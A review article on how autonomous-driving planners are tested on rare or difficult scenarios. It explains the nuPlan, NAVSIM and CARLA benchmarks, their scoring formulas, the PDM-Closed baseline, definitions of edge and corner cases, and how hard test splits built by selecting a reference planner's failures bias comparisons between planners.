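# Long-tail driving scenarios as tests of autonomous planners

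## Planners, simulators and driving scores

A self-driving car's planner is the software that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Most of the time this is easy, because the car only has to follow its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle in front. The hard cases are the many situations that each come up rarely, which researchers call the long tail. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced a widely used driving simulator, gives as examples road construction, a child running onto the road, an accident ahead, and a driver on the wrong side. It also explains that researchers use simulation for such tests because some of these scenes are too dangerous to stage and a single research car cannot collect enough of them.

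Researchers have compiled many sets of rare or difficult driving scenarios and published planners' scores on them. Those scores are hard to interpret without knowing what information the planner had and how the benchmark calculated the score.

### What a planner receives and produces

In the usual design, perception software turns camera images and laser scans into a list of objects with positions and speeds. The planner uses that list, a map and a route to produce a trajectory, which is a series of timed positions and headings. A controller then works out the steering, throttle and braking needed to follow it.

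Many researchers test the planner alone, giving it the true positions of all road users and an accurate map so that perception errors cannot affect the result. A planner that works from such inputs is an object-level planner. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) calls such planners "privileged" and notes that a real perception system could supply these inputs only at lower accuracy. An end-to-end planner works directly from camera or other sensor data. If it hits a pedestrian, it may have made a bad decision or failed to detect the pedestrian, and researchers cannot tell which from the score alone.

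Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, roughly tested how much perfect information about other road users helps a planner. They added random errors to the road users' positions and sizes, with a spread taken from a real-time perception system. A learned planner's driving score fell from 67 to 64 out of 100. That is a small loss, but the errors only shifted and resized objects and never removed any, such as a pedestrian, from the planner's input.

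The same paper describes nuPlan, the main benchmark for object-level planners. nuPlan contains 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and software sorts moments from it into 73 scenario types. Each simulation starts from one of these moments and runs for 15 seconds. The recordings exclude night and heavy rain, which would have made the automatic labels less accurate, so nuPlan doesn't test planners in those conditions.

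nuScenes is older. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, published 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with camera, radar and laser data. They built it for detecting and tracking objects, and developers of end-to-end planners adopted it later. It makes a poor planning test. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), about 75% of its scenarios are plain straight driving, and a small network that ignored the cameras and used only the car's own motion matched the best planners of its time.

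That paper introduced the NAVSIM benchmark in response to these faults. NAVSIM gives end-to-end planners real camera and laser data from nuPlan's recordings. On the unfiltered data, a car that simply holds its speed and heading scores 79 out of 100, against 91 for the human driver. To remove trivial moments, NAVSIM's developers dropped every one where this rule scored above 80. They also dropped those where the human scored below 80, which mostly had faulty labels. After filtering, the rule scored 22 and the human 95. The resulting test set, navtest, has about 12,000 moments.

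In CARLA, the car drives whole routes through artificial towns, with simulated sensors and software-controlled traffic. The simulator runs on a game engine and uses no recordings. Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes that each contain one difficult situation, is now the default closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end planners, according to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026).

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

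An open-loop test scores each plan from a recorded moment, without letting the planner continue from where its plan would have taken the car. Suppose a planner has a slight fault, and each of its plans takes the car half a metre to the left of the human driver's line. The test records an error of half a metre, then starts the next plan from the human's line again. After a hundred plans, the average error is still half a metre, which looks acceptable.

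In a closed-loop test, the planner drives in simulation, and each new plan starts from wherever the last one left the car. If the car is off its line, a competent planner steers back, but one trained only to copy well-centred human driving has seen few examples of this situation and may keep drifting until the car leaves the road. The open-loop test can also be too harsh, because it counts an error even when the car moved over half a metre to give a cyclist more room.

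A planner's open-loop and closed-loop scores can differ greatly. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on only the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion, with no information about other vehicles. It got the best open-loop score of any planner they tested, 86 out of 100, but only about 50 in closed-loop driving. A simple rule-based planner did the reverse, scoring 38 open-loop and 76 closed-loop. Because a planner can get the top open-loop score while ignoring all other traffic, that score is very weak evidence of how well it drives.

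NAVSIM combines features of open-loop and closed-loop tests. The planner makes one plan for the next four seconds and never revises it, as in an open-loop test, but the benchmark simulates the plan and scores what happens, including collisions. *NAVSIM* compared 151 planners and found that this kind of score tracked closed-loop results better than distance from the human path did. The score is still a stand-in for closed-loop testing, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points to cases where the ranking of planners changes between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The survey argues that nobody should call a method the state of the art without naming the test protocol.

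Closed-loop tests also differ in how other road users behave. Under log replay, they repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle (the car the tested planner drives) does, so if it brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind may hit it. Reactive traffic responds to the ego vehicle. In nuPlan, reactive vehicles follow a simple car-following rule, but pedestrians and cyclists still replay their recordings because the developers judged their behaviour too hard to model.

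Neither version is very lifelike. Dauner and colleagues point out that replayed cars are far too aggressive and rule-following cars too passive. The human driver's recorded path scores 94 against replayed traffic but only 80 against reactive traffic, presumably because a fixed path cannot adjust to cars that move differently than they did in the recording. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rule that controls reactive traffic with a learned model whose vehicles also yield, change lanes and cut in.

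### IDM and PDM-Closed

The car-following rule is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways, and it covers a single lane. It sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (g / s)²]

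Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v₀ the speed it would like to reach, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and g the gap it wants. The wanted gap is

g = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

where s₀ is the distance kept at a standstill, T a time headway, Δv the speed at which the car is closing on the one ahead, and b a comfortable rate of braking. nuPlan's default settings are s₀ = 1 m, T = 1.5 s, a = 1 m/s², b = 3 m/s² and v₀ = 10 m/s. A car doing 5 m/s behind another at the same speed therefore wants a gap of 8.5 m. At 17 m it accelerates at about 0.7 m/s², and at 8.5 m it roughly holds its speed.

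To turn IDM into a planner, nuPlan's developers added a search through the map for a chain of lane centre lines that leads to the goal. The car stays on that line and IDM sets its speed. Dauner and colleagues extended this into PDM-Closed, which has become the usual yardstick for difficulty. It works in six steps:

1. Find the lane centre line along the route, as IDM does.
2. Forecast the other road users by assuming that each keeps its present speed and direction.
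3. Generate 15 candidate paths, by running IDM at five target speeds (20% to 100% of the speed limit) and at three positions: on the centre line, one metre to its left and one metre to its right.
4. Simulate each candidate for four seconds.
5. Score each one for safety, rule-keeping, progress and comfort, and take the best.
6. If even the best candidate would collide within two seconds, brake hard.

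No part of this procedure is learned from training data. The reactive closed-loop score drops slightly when any part is removed, from 92 to 89 without the sideways options, to 88 without the choice of speeds, and to 86 without the forecast. The team won the 2023 nuPlan challenge with a hybrid that added a learned component. This component changed only the part of the trajectory after the first two seconds, which nuPlan's controller does not use, so it raised the open-loop score without changing how the car drove.

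### From a drive to a number

nuPlan's closed-loop score (CLS) runs from 0 to 100. Its logic is that good behaviour elsewhere cannot buy back a serious fault. For each scenario, nuPlan first takes a weighted average of four measures: safe time margins to other road users (weight 5), progress along the route (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). It then multiplies that average by penalty factors for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic and failing to make progress. A factor of zero wipes out the scenario. The CLS is the mean over all scenarios.

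NAVSIM's score, the PDMS, is a shorter version of the same idea, and takes its name from the planner family to which PDM-Closed belongs:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP) / 12

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define the terms as follows.

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 if it hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist.
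- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 1 if the whole car stays on the drivable surface and 0 if any corner leaves it.
- TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the car, continuing at its current speed and heading, would always be more than 0.9 seconds from a collision, and 0 otherwise.
- C (comfort) is 1 if measures such as acceleration and its rate of change stay within limits drawn from human driving, and 0 otherwise.
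- EP (ego progress) runs from 0 to 1. It is the distance covered along the route as a share of what PDM-Closed estimates a car could safely cover.

A plan with no faults and a progress of 0.8 scores (5 + 2 + 4) / 12, or 0.917. If the same plan includes an at-fault collision with another car, NC is 0 and so is the score. If it clips a traffic cone instead, the score is 0.458. A collision is at fault when the front of the ego vehicle hits something, when the object is stationary, or when the contact is on the side while the ego vehicle is in an intersection or across more than one lane. The score does not change if another car hits the ego vehicle from behind, so the benchmark does little to reward planners for tracking the traffic behind them.

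The human driver scores 94.8 on navtest (papers usually multiply the PDMS by 100). Almost the whole shortfall comes from progress, which averages 87.5. In effect, the human loses points for driving more slowly than PDM-Closed's estimate of what is possible. End-to-end planners have nearly caught up on this score: the best ones in the 2024 paper's comparison scored 84.0, and *PlanWAM* (2026) reports 93.8. The test therefore has little room left to separate good planners, though a one-point gap on single four-second plans does not mean that the planner drives almost as well as a person.

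Other benchmarks score plans differently. NAVSIM's second version uses an extended score, EPDMS, with more rule checks and a second stage of testing, according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). Waymo's Rater Feedback Score compares a plan with paths that people have rated. CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction, according to its *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*.

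CARLA's penalties are milder than NAVSIM's. One collision with a pedestrian halves the score, so a car that hits someone and then finishes its route without further faults still gets 50. CARLA's maintainers softened the formula in March 2025, after teams discovered that the old one let a car score higher by stopping partway than by finishing and risking more infractions. They advise against comparing scores from before and after the change.

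### The result that led to harder tests

Dauner and colleagues also assembled Val14, the ordinary nuPlan test set that most later papers use. It has 1,118 scenarios of 14 types, with up to 100 of each. PDM-Closed scored 92 on it in 2023 with reactive traffic and 93 with replayed traffic. The best purely learned planner in the comparison scored 72 and 73, respectively.

PDM-Closed cannot change lanes; it can shift at most one metre to either side of the centre line. Its developers list this as a limitation and say that attempted lane changes often ended in collisions while the car was between two lanes. Yet against replayed traffic, it scored within a point of the human driver's recorded path. A planner with this limitation can only score that well if the test rarely requires a lane change or barely penalises a car for staying in its lane.

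PDM-Closed picks its path with something very close to the benchmark's own scoring formula, which may be an unfair advantage, but this seems to explain only a small part of its result. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) tested a textbook planner that also generates candidate paths along the route but ranks them by its own criteria. That planner scored 90.0 on Val14, 2.8 points below PDM-Closed. Learned planners have closed most of the gap too. In 2025, the one that Jaeger and colleagues trained by trial and error in simulation scored 91.3 against replayed traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic. With such different methods scoring within a few points of each other near the top, Val14 could no longer show which planner copes better when driving gets difficult.

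Researchers therefore looked for cases where following the lane is not enough, and they used PDM-Closed itself to find them. The test set Test14-hard, for example, consists of nuPlan scenarios on which PDM-Closed does badly. The drawback, as *RAD-LAD* (2026) points out, is that long-tail benchmarks partly reflect the design limits of PDM-Closed. A planner that can move over by only one metre cannot get past a van parked across the lane, though most human drivers would go round it.

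## What makes a driving case long-tail

*SAH-Drive* (2025) presents getting past an illegally parked vehicle as a typical long-tail case and describes nuPlan as lacking long-tail scenarios. Vans block lanes in most cities every day, so such cases seem to be rarer in the data than on the road. Other researchers use the term for situations that are rare in real traffic, defeat a particular planner, resemble real crashes, or call for an unusual response. These meanings overlap, but each one leads to a different test set.

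### Rare on the road

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), the paper behind the interPlan benchmark, describes long-tail scenarios as so rare in real driving that a large dataset may not contain them. There is no agreed threshold for "rare". Waymo set the threshold at 0.03% of driving for one of its test sets. In their survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) set no number and use a different criterion, which is whether the situation would come up often enough in a full-size fleet to need specific design attention. Most drivers will never meet an event that happens once in ten million miles, but a fleet driving a million miles a day would meet one about every ten days.

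The tail is long because there are many different rare situations. Koopman (2018) illustrates why this matters with hypothetical numbers. Suppose a fleet meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring every 100 million miles, the fleet meets each kind about ten times and engineers can, with luck, fix them all. If there are instead 100,000 kinds at the same overall rate, each occurs every 100 billion miles, and the fleet meets only about 1% of them. Fixing those one by one raises the average distance between surprises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

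Rarity alone is a poor guide for choosing a planner's test cases. It depends on how finely someone sorts the situations, since any street scene is unique if described in enough detail. Rare situations also include harmless oddities. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. The disco ball may confuse a camera system, but an object-level planner receives the person as an ordinary pedestrian.

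New kinds of objects can also cause problems, even if they later become common. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, note that many detection datasets contain no electric scooters, so a detector would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. For this reason, Rahmani and colleagues count "novel" situations as edge cases alongside rare ones.

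### Edge cases and corner cases

Engineers also speak of edge cases and corner cases, and some distinguish between them. An edge case has one parameter at an extreme, such as exceptionally poor visibility. A corner case is an unusual combination of ordinary factors. Rahmani and colleagues give the example of sudden braking in dense traffic on a curved road in moderate rain. DIN SAE SPEC 91381, a 2019 specification quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021), defines a corner case in much the same way, as a combination of values that the system could handle separately but that together form a rare and challenging condition.

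Standards bodies have not agreed on how to define these terms. BSI, the British standards body, began with nearly the same wording in January 2020, according to its *Corner case* (2020), but dropped the reference to the system's capabilities within months. BSI's *Edge case* (2022) describes a corner case as a combination of rare values, which would exclude the rainy curve because none of its elements is rare. ARCADE (2021), the record of a European workshop, noted that the DIN SAE specification and a United Nations working group defined "edge case" differently. Most researchers use the two terms interchangeably, and "long-tail" usually covers both.

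The distinction is still useful to a tester, who can thicken the fog step by step until a planner fails but cannot test every combination of conditions. Suppose 30 independent conditions are each present 10% of the time. Any particular four occur together only 0.01% of the time, but there are 27,405 ways to choose four, and at least four conditions are present about 35% of the time. Real conditions are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a car can spend much of its time in rare combinations while hardly ever meeting the same one twice.

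### Rare in the training data

Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* calls anything under-represented in the training data an edge case, however common it is on the road. High-visibility vests, for example, are an edge case if the developers avoided construction zones when they collected their data. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction work.

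Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, turned this idea into a formal definition. Let x be a sensor reading, such as a camera image, and y its correct label. Let P be the distribution of the training data. Then the pair is a corner case if and only if

P(x, y) ≈ 0

Corner cases can be semantic or covariate. A semantic corner case has something unfamiliar in part of an otherwise familiar scene, such as an aeroplane on the road for a system trained only on street scenes in good weather. In a covariate corner case, the whole sensor reading looks different although its contents are familiar, as when the same system encounters fog.

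A case therefore stops being a corner case once developers add it to the training data. This definition fits how machine learning works and resolves some oddities in older lists. Schmidt and colleagues mention one list that counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, even though some commercial systems operate only in traffic jams. Applying the definition still takes judgement, because no new photograph exactly matches an old one. Software has to estimate how close a new photograph is to the training data, and someone has to choose the cut-off.

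The definition has bigger problems for planners. Schmidt and colleagues wrote it for perception and acknowledge that it doesn't cover risky situations the system has seen before. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car may be well represented in the data, but the case is still difficult because the car must slow down before anyone is visible.

Adding data may also fail to fix the behaviour. Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. A rule-based planner such as PDM-Closed has no training data, so the definition cannot identify its hard cases. Koopman says that any mistake not caused by faulty equipment is an edge case by definition. Used that way, the term is useless for predicting where a planner will fail, because it applies only after the failure.

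### Hard for planners, or dangerous for people

Developers who select cases on which a reference planner fails, as with Test14-hard, don't have to consider how rare those cases are, and the cases may be quite ordinary. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why leading driving models fail at simple turns, uses 269 turns from three simulation benchmarks, each with a recording of a human driving it. It counts five kinds of failure: causing a collision, leaving the drivable area, not taking the turn, stalling, and never reaching the junction.

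Cases that researchers call long-tail can be easy. *SteerVLA* (2026) chose 11 categories of CARLA routes from Bench2Drive as "what we believe to be the long-tail subset". In one category, a pedestrian crosses the road away from a crossing, and an earlier planner, SimLingo, scored a perfect 100 on that category's ten routes.

Crash records provide a criterion that does not depend on any planner. *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007), written for the road safety agency NHTSA, covers the 5.9 million police-reported US crashes in 2004 that involved a car or other light vehicle. It sorts them into 37 types, mainly by what the vehicles were doing just before the crash, and ranks the types by frequency, cost and "functional years lost", which adds years of life lost through deaths to years of capacity lost through injuries.

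Crash types rank very differently by frequency than by years lost. Running into a stopped vehicle ahead was the most frequent type, with 975,000 crashes and 240,000 years lost, or about a quarter of a year per crash. Hitting a pedestrian while driving normally accounted for only 39,000 crashes but 144,000 years lost, or 3.7 years per crash. Abrecht and colleagues describe risk as exposure multiplied by severity, and by that measure a rare event can matter as much as a common one.

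An update by Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data*, arranged 36 types into nine groups:

- loss of control
- road departure
- animals
- pedestrians
- cyclists
- lane changes
- vehicles from the opposite direction
- rear-end crashes
- crossing paths

These groups cover 94% of fatal light-vehicle crashes and 89% of all police-reported ones. A short list can cover this much because the types are broad, and the long tail is in the variety within each type. For example, a toddler chasing a ball at noon and an adult in dark clothes on an unlit road at midnight can fall into the same type.

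The typology also describes how people crash, but automated cars may crash for different reasons. Song, Hu and colleagues, in *Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Driving*, list two crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot drove into an overturned white truck it had failed to recognise in bright daylight. A test set built only from human crash statistics would give such cases little weight.

Many safety researchers call a case they select by risk a "critical scenario". *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) defines it as one that could cause harm and needs explicit investigation, and does not mention frequency. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) combines rarity and risk, defining corner cases as data that "occur infrequently or represent a critical situation". That definition would include both a harmless disco ball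 and an everyday left turn across fast traffic.

The examples below show how weakly rarity, difficulty and danger can be related. The crash figures come from Najm and colleagues. The results for leaving a parking space and for loss of control come from *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025), which compared eight planners in CARLA.

| Situation | Rare on the road? | Hard for planners? | Dangerous? |
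|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead | No | No; even IDM can handle it | Yes; 16% of crashes and 9% of years lost |
| Leaving a parking space | No | For some; three of eight planners completed under 2% of the route | Not very; parking crashes account for 0.4% of years lost |
| Sudden loss of control | Yes | Mostly no; seven of eight planners completed the route | Yes; 9% of crashes and 17% of years lost |
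| Pedestrian with a disco ball on the pavement | Yes | Not for an object-level planner | No |

The loss-of-control result warrants some caution because a planner can complete a route and still commit faults along the way, and a simulated skid may be much milder than a real one.

### Unusual in a way that changes the response

For planners, the most useful criterion may be whether the situation changes what the car has to do. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *ExceptionDrive* that sorting cases by the objects in them does not work for planner tests. The car may have to stop for a vehicle that blocks the lane, yield to the same vehicle if it is crossing a junction, or go round it if there is enough room. Conversely, a collapsed road surface and a pile of debris look nothing alike, but the car may have to keep out of the area in both cases.

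They therefore define 21 tasks by the area the car must avoid and the acceptable responses. The tasks fall into six families: sudden emergence, lane blockage, bypass and gap conflicts, signal and rule conflicts, intersection conflicts, and road-surface hazards. Several responses can be right in the same case, so the planner need not match one ideal path. nuReasoning, a dataset built from recorded driving, also selects events by whether they change the car's behaviour.

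This criterion leaves out oddities that the car should ignore, even though ignoring them can be hard. Koopman imagines a student at a street corner wearing a T-shirt with a large stop sign printed on it. The car should treat the student like any other pedestrian, but it might stop because its perception system detects a stop sign. End-to-end planners also need tests of this kind.

### Objects, layouts, behaviour and conditions

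Whatever the definition, a case can be unusual in several respects:

- Objects: Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations that tell drivers to give way to crossing jet fighters.
- Road layouts: the "Magic Roundabout" in Swindon, England, has five small roundabouts arranged around a central one. Roadworks create new layouts overnight.
- Behaviour: a pedestrian may step out just as the car arrives. Local customs count too, such as the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic when the light goes green.
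- Conditions: examples are fog, flooding, or oil on an otherwise dry road.

Work zones often combine these features. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs thousands of them from dashcam videos. The scenes contain cones and barrels, lanes that workers have closed but the map shows as open, and drivers who cross a double yellow line because the temporary route requires it. A planner that treats the map and lane markings as final will make mistakes in these scenes. The paper describes work zones as a persistent failure mode for commercial driving systems as of 2026.

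The planner's inputs determine how much of this a test can cover. An object-level planner receives a strange object as a box with a size, a position and perhaps a category. Fog has no effect on it unless the simulator limits what the planner can see or changes the road's grip. Tests of object-level planners therefore mostly cover layouts and behaviour. *Space, Time, and Interaction* (2022) sorts unusual trajectories into 31 categories, which suits these tests better than the older classifications of images for camera systems.

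### Four classes of manoeuvre

*UniPlanner* (2025) illustrates its planner's behaviour with four cases from Test14-hard, captioned "High-Speed Accident Avoidance", "Pedestrian-Regulated Turn", "U-Turn" and "Right Turn with Spatial Constraints". The examples are hand-picked, the captions have no formal definitions, and no published benchmark appears to use the four as its categories. A case can also belong to one of these classes without being long-tail. The same paper shows a sharp turn and a turn across a busy pedestrian crossing from Test14-random, the ordinary counterpart of Test14-hard. The classes are useful because they make different demands on a planner, although "accident avoidance" and "pedestrian-regulated turn" each have two meanings.

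Accident avoidance can mean driving past a crash that has already happened, as in SteerVLA's "traffic accident" category and interPlan's accident sites. The planner has to infer that the vehicles ahead, unlike a queue at a red light, will not move off. It then has to find a way around them, watch for people on foot, and return to its lane.

If the only way round an obstacle is through the oncoming lane, the planner has to look far ahead. Suppose the car needs 40 m of that lane and drives at 5 m/s. It will be in the lane for 8 seconds, during which an oncoming car at 15 m/s covers 120 m. The lane must therefore be clear for at least 160 m, before any safety margin. A planner that simulates only four seconds ahead, as PDM-Closed does, cannot check the whole manoeuvre before starting it.

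The other meaning is avoiding an imminent collision. The planner must recognise within a second or two that another road user will not behave as expected, and then brake, steer or do both. At 30 m/s, stopping with hard braking of 8 m/s² takes 56 m. Moving 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds, or 27 m of road, leaving aside the room needed to straighten up. At 15 m/s the two distances are nearly equal, at 14 m and 13 m. Steering therefore helps most at high speed, but only if the space beside the car is free and the planner has correctly predicted the other vehicle's movement. According to Song and colleagues, a Zoox robotaxi crashed in Las Vegas in 2025 because it wrongly predicted where a car edging out of a side lane would go, and so made an unsafe evasive manoeuvre.

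*UniPlanner*'s example fits neither meaning well. The baseline planner slows down early as an accident develops ahead and gets trapped between other vehicles, while UniPlanner keeps its speed and gets through before the accident happens. Keeping speed worked in this recording, but slowing down is usually the right response to trouble ahead.

In a pedestrian-regulated turn, the car usually has to time its turn around people crossing. The planner has to judge who is about to step out, wait for them, and go once the last person has cleared its path. In *UniPlanner*'s example, the baseline gives way correctly but then never moves again, a failure that a test checking only for collisions would miss.

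The phrase can also describe a turn directed by a person in the road, such as a police officer or a construction worker. The planner must work out whether the person has authority over traffic and what the person's signals mean, and it may have to disregard a traffic light. Koopman compares two scenes that each have a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the pole is fixed and the person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If a worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". A planner that receives only positions, sizes and speeds cannot tell these scenes apart. Testing this kind of turn requires an end-to-end planner, or an input that describes gestures and signs.

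For a U-turn, the planner must check that the turn is legal, that the car can finish it before oncoming traffic arrives, and that the road is wide enough. A typical car needs about 11 m between kerbs. On a narrower road it must make a three-point turn, driving forwards, backwards and forwards again. It may block both lanes while doing so, so the planner must also judge whether approaching drivers will wait. A planner like PDM-Closed, which only drives forwards along lane centre lines, cannot make a three-point turn. Crash statistics contain little information about these manoeuvres, because none of the 37 NHTSA types is specific to U-turns and only 0.5% of the light vehicles in the 2004 crashes were making one.

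A constrained turn leaves little margin because of a narrow road, parked cars or a tight curve. The planner has to account for the car's whole outline, because the rear wheels cut inside the path of the front ones. If the middle of the front axle follows a circle of radius R and the wheelbase is L, the middle of the rear axle follows one of radius √(R² − L²). With R = 6 m and L = 2.9 m, the rear radius is 5.25 m, so the rear axle runs 0.75 m closer to the inside kerb. The planner may have to swing wide first, or stop and let another vehicle through.

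Small differences in the starting position can determine whether such a turn succeeds. *LaWanle* therefore uses eight different starts for each of the 99 turns it takes from HUGSIM, one of its three source benchmarks. Some move the car half a metre to one side, turn it three degrees, or change its speed by 1 m/s.

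## Hard splits selected from recorded driving

The easiest way to get difficult cases is to select them from existing recordings. The streets and road users are real, and researchers can keep their current simulator and scoring method. They call the resulting subset a hard split. But someone has to decide which recorded moments count as hard, and this decision affects which planner scores best.

### Four ways to choose

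Test14-hard is the most widely used hard split for object-level planners. Cheng, Chen and colleagues built it for *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023) to study long-tail scenarios. They ran PDM-Closed on 100 nuPlan scenarios of each of 14 types and kept the 20 of each type with the lowest scores, 280 in total. For comparison, they also drew 20 of each type at random to form Test14-random. Because every type contributes 20 scenarios, a type that PDM-Closed handles well counts as much as one it handles badly.

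Navsafe is a hard split for end-to-end planners, selected using both a planner's scores and human judgement. In *Centaur*, Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) started from navtest, the ordinary NAVSIM test set, and sorted its recordings by the average score of Hydra-MDP, a strong end-to-end planner. Annotators then went through the sorted recordings, put single frames into categories and looked for more examples of each category. They took further categories from NHTSA's typology of crashes, sorted navtest again and repeated the process. The final split contains 229 of navtest's 12,146 frames in ten categories. These categories correspond only loosely to NHTSA's crash types, since they include places and conditions such as roundabouts, exit ramps and bad weather.

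Interactive1k doesn't depend on any planner's failures. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, gave each recording in the validation part of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset an interactivity score:

S = λ × Σ wᵢ × min(cᵢ / τᵢ, 1)

Each cᵢ measures one feature of the recording, wᵢ is its weight, and τᵢ is the level above which more of the feature adds nothing. The features are:

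- the number of road users whose recorded paths cross the ego vehicle's path
- changes in the ego vehicle's acceleration and steering
- the number of time steps in which it is less than 3 seconds from a collision
- the number of road users within 40 m
- the distance to its goal

The factor λ is 1 if reaching the goal requires a lane change or a turn, and 0.5 otherwise. S runs from 0 to 1, so a drive straight ahead cannot score above 0.5, however heavy the traffic. The 1,000 recordings with the highest scores form Interactive1k, and 1,000 random ones form Random1k. The formula finds busy scenes, which are not necessarily rare. An ordinary junction at rush hour would score much higher than an empty street with a fallen tree across it.

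Navhard is part of the second version of NAVSIM. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) describe its scenes as challenging and give unprotected turns and dense traffic as examples. Navhard contains 450 recorded moments from nuPlan and 5,462 computer-rendered camera views from nearby positions. Because navhard needs rendered views, Cao and colleagues dropped recordings with water droplets or flares in the camera images, reconstructions that looked poor, and scenes with fewer than five usable rendered views. This makes the images more trustworthy but removes some of the conditions that make it hard to drive by camera.

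### The selection effect

Suppose two planners, A and B, each fail a tenth of all scenarios, and their failures are unrelated. A researcher runs A on 100 scenarios and keeps the 20 on which it does worst. These include all ten of A's failures, so A passes 50% of the hard split. B played no part in the selection, so it still fails only about a tenth of the split and passes about 90%. B looks far better, although the two planners are equally good. If the researcher had used B to select the scenarios, A would have looked better by the same margin.

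Real planners' failures overlap because some scenarios are hard for all of them. Suppose B fails five of the ten scenarios that A fails and five of the other 90. B's pass rate then drops from 90% overall to about 72% on the split because some scenarios are hard for both planners, but its 22-point lead over A still comes entirely from how the split was selected.

Test14-hard is harder than the random set for planners in general, and harder still for PDM-Closed, the planner used to select its scenarios. *Reasoning Multi-Agent Behavioral Topology for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists scores for both sets. With replayed traffic, PDM-Closed's score was 25 points lower on the hard set, falling from 90.1 to 65.1. The scores of six learned planners fell by 12 to 20 points, and the score of the human driver's recorded path fell by 8. If the other planners' failures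 were unrelated to PDM-Closed's, their scores would have stayed about the same.

The pattern is weaker in reactive traffic, where PDM-Closed fell by 16 points, well within the range for the learned planners. This would make sense if Cheng and colleagues had used replayed traffic in their selection run, since the handicap would then appear mostly in replayed traffic.

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* tests sixteen textbook planners. All sixteen score below PDM-Closed on Val14 with replayed traffic, yet four of them beat it on Test14-hard with reactive traffic. One of the four, which finds its path by growing a tree of random samples, scores 82.8 on Val14, ten points behind PDM-Closed, but 75.9 on Test14-hard, where PDM-Closed scores 75.2. This is probably because the planner has different weaknesses, which the cases were not selected to expose, rather than because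 random trees are especially good at the long tail.

The same thing seems to happen on navsafe, whose scenes were sorted using Hydra-MDP. On navtest, Hydra-MDP scores about 91 and LTF, an older camera-only planner, scores about 84, but on navsafe LTF scores higher in six of the ten categories. The table gives the PDMS that Sima and colleagues report for each category.

| Category | Frames | LTF | Hydra-MDP | Centaur | Human |
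|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering by a ramp | 51 | 70.6 | 65.5 | 75.0 | 97.2 |
| Leaving by a ramp | 45 | 43.8 | 37.7 | 61.4 | 95.2 |
| Bad weather | 39 | 62.8 | 35.7 | 60.2 | 90.7 |
| Unprotected left turn | 28 | 59.4 | 64.9 | 73.6 | 94.3 |
| Yellow light | 23 | 70.2 | 34.3 | 65.0 | 97.6 |
| Uncommon traffic sign | 12 | 55.3 | 59.6 | 85.2 | 95.8 |
| Yielding, e.g. to pedestrians | 11 | 47.5 | 71.6 | 59.3 | 91.5 |
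| Overtaking with a lane change | 8 | 55.8 | 43.3 | 83.6 | 94.1 |
| Roundabout | 7 | 42.8 | 32.6 | 76.5 | 96.4 |
| No marked lanes, e.g. car parks | 5 | 31.5 | 38.1 | 79.8 | 93.7 |

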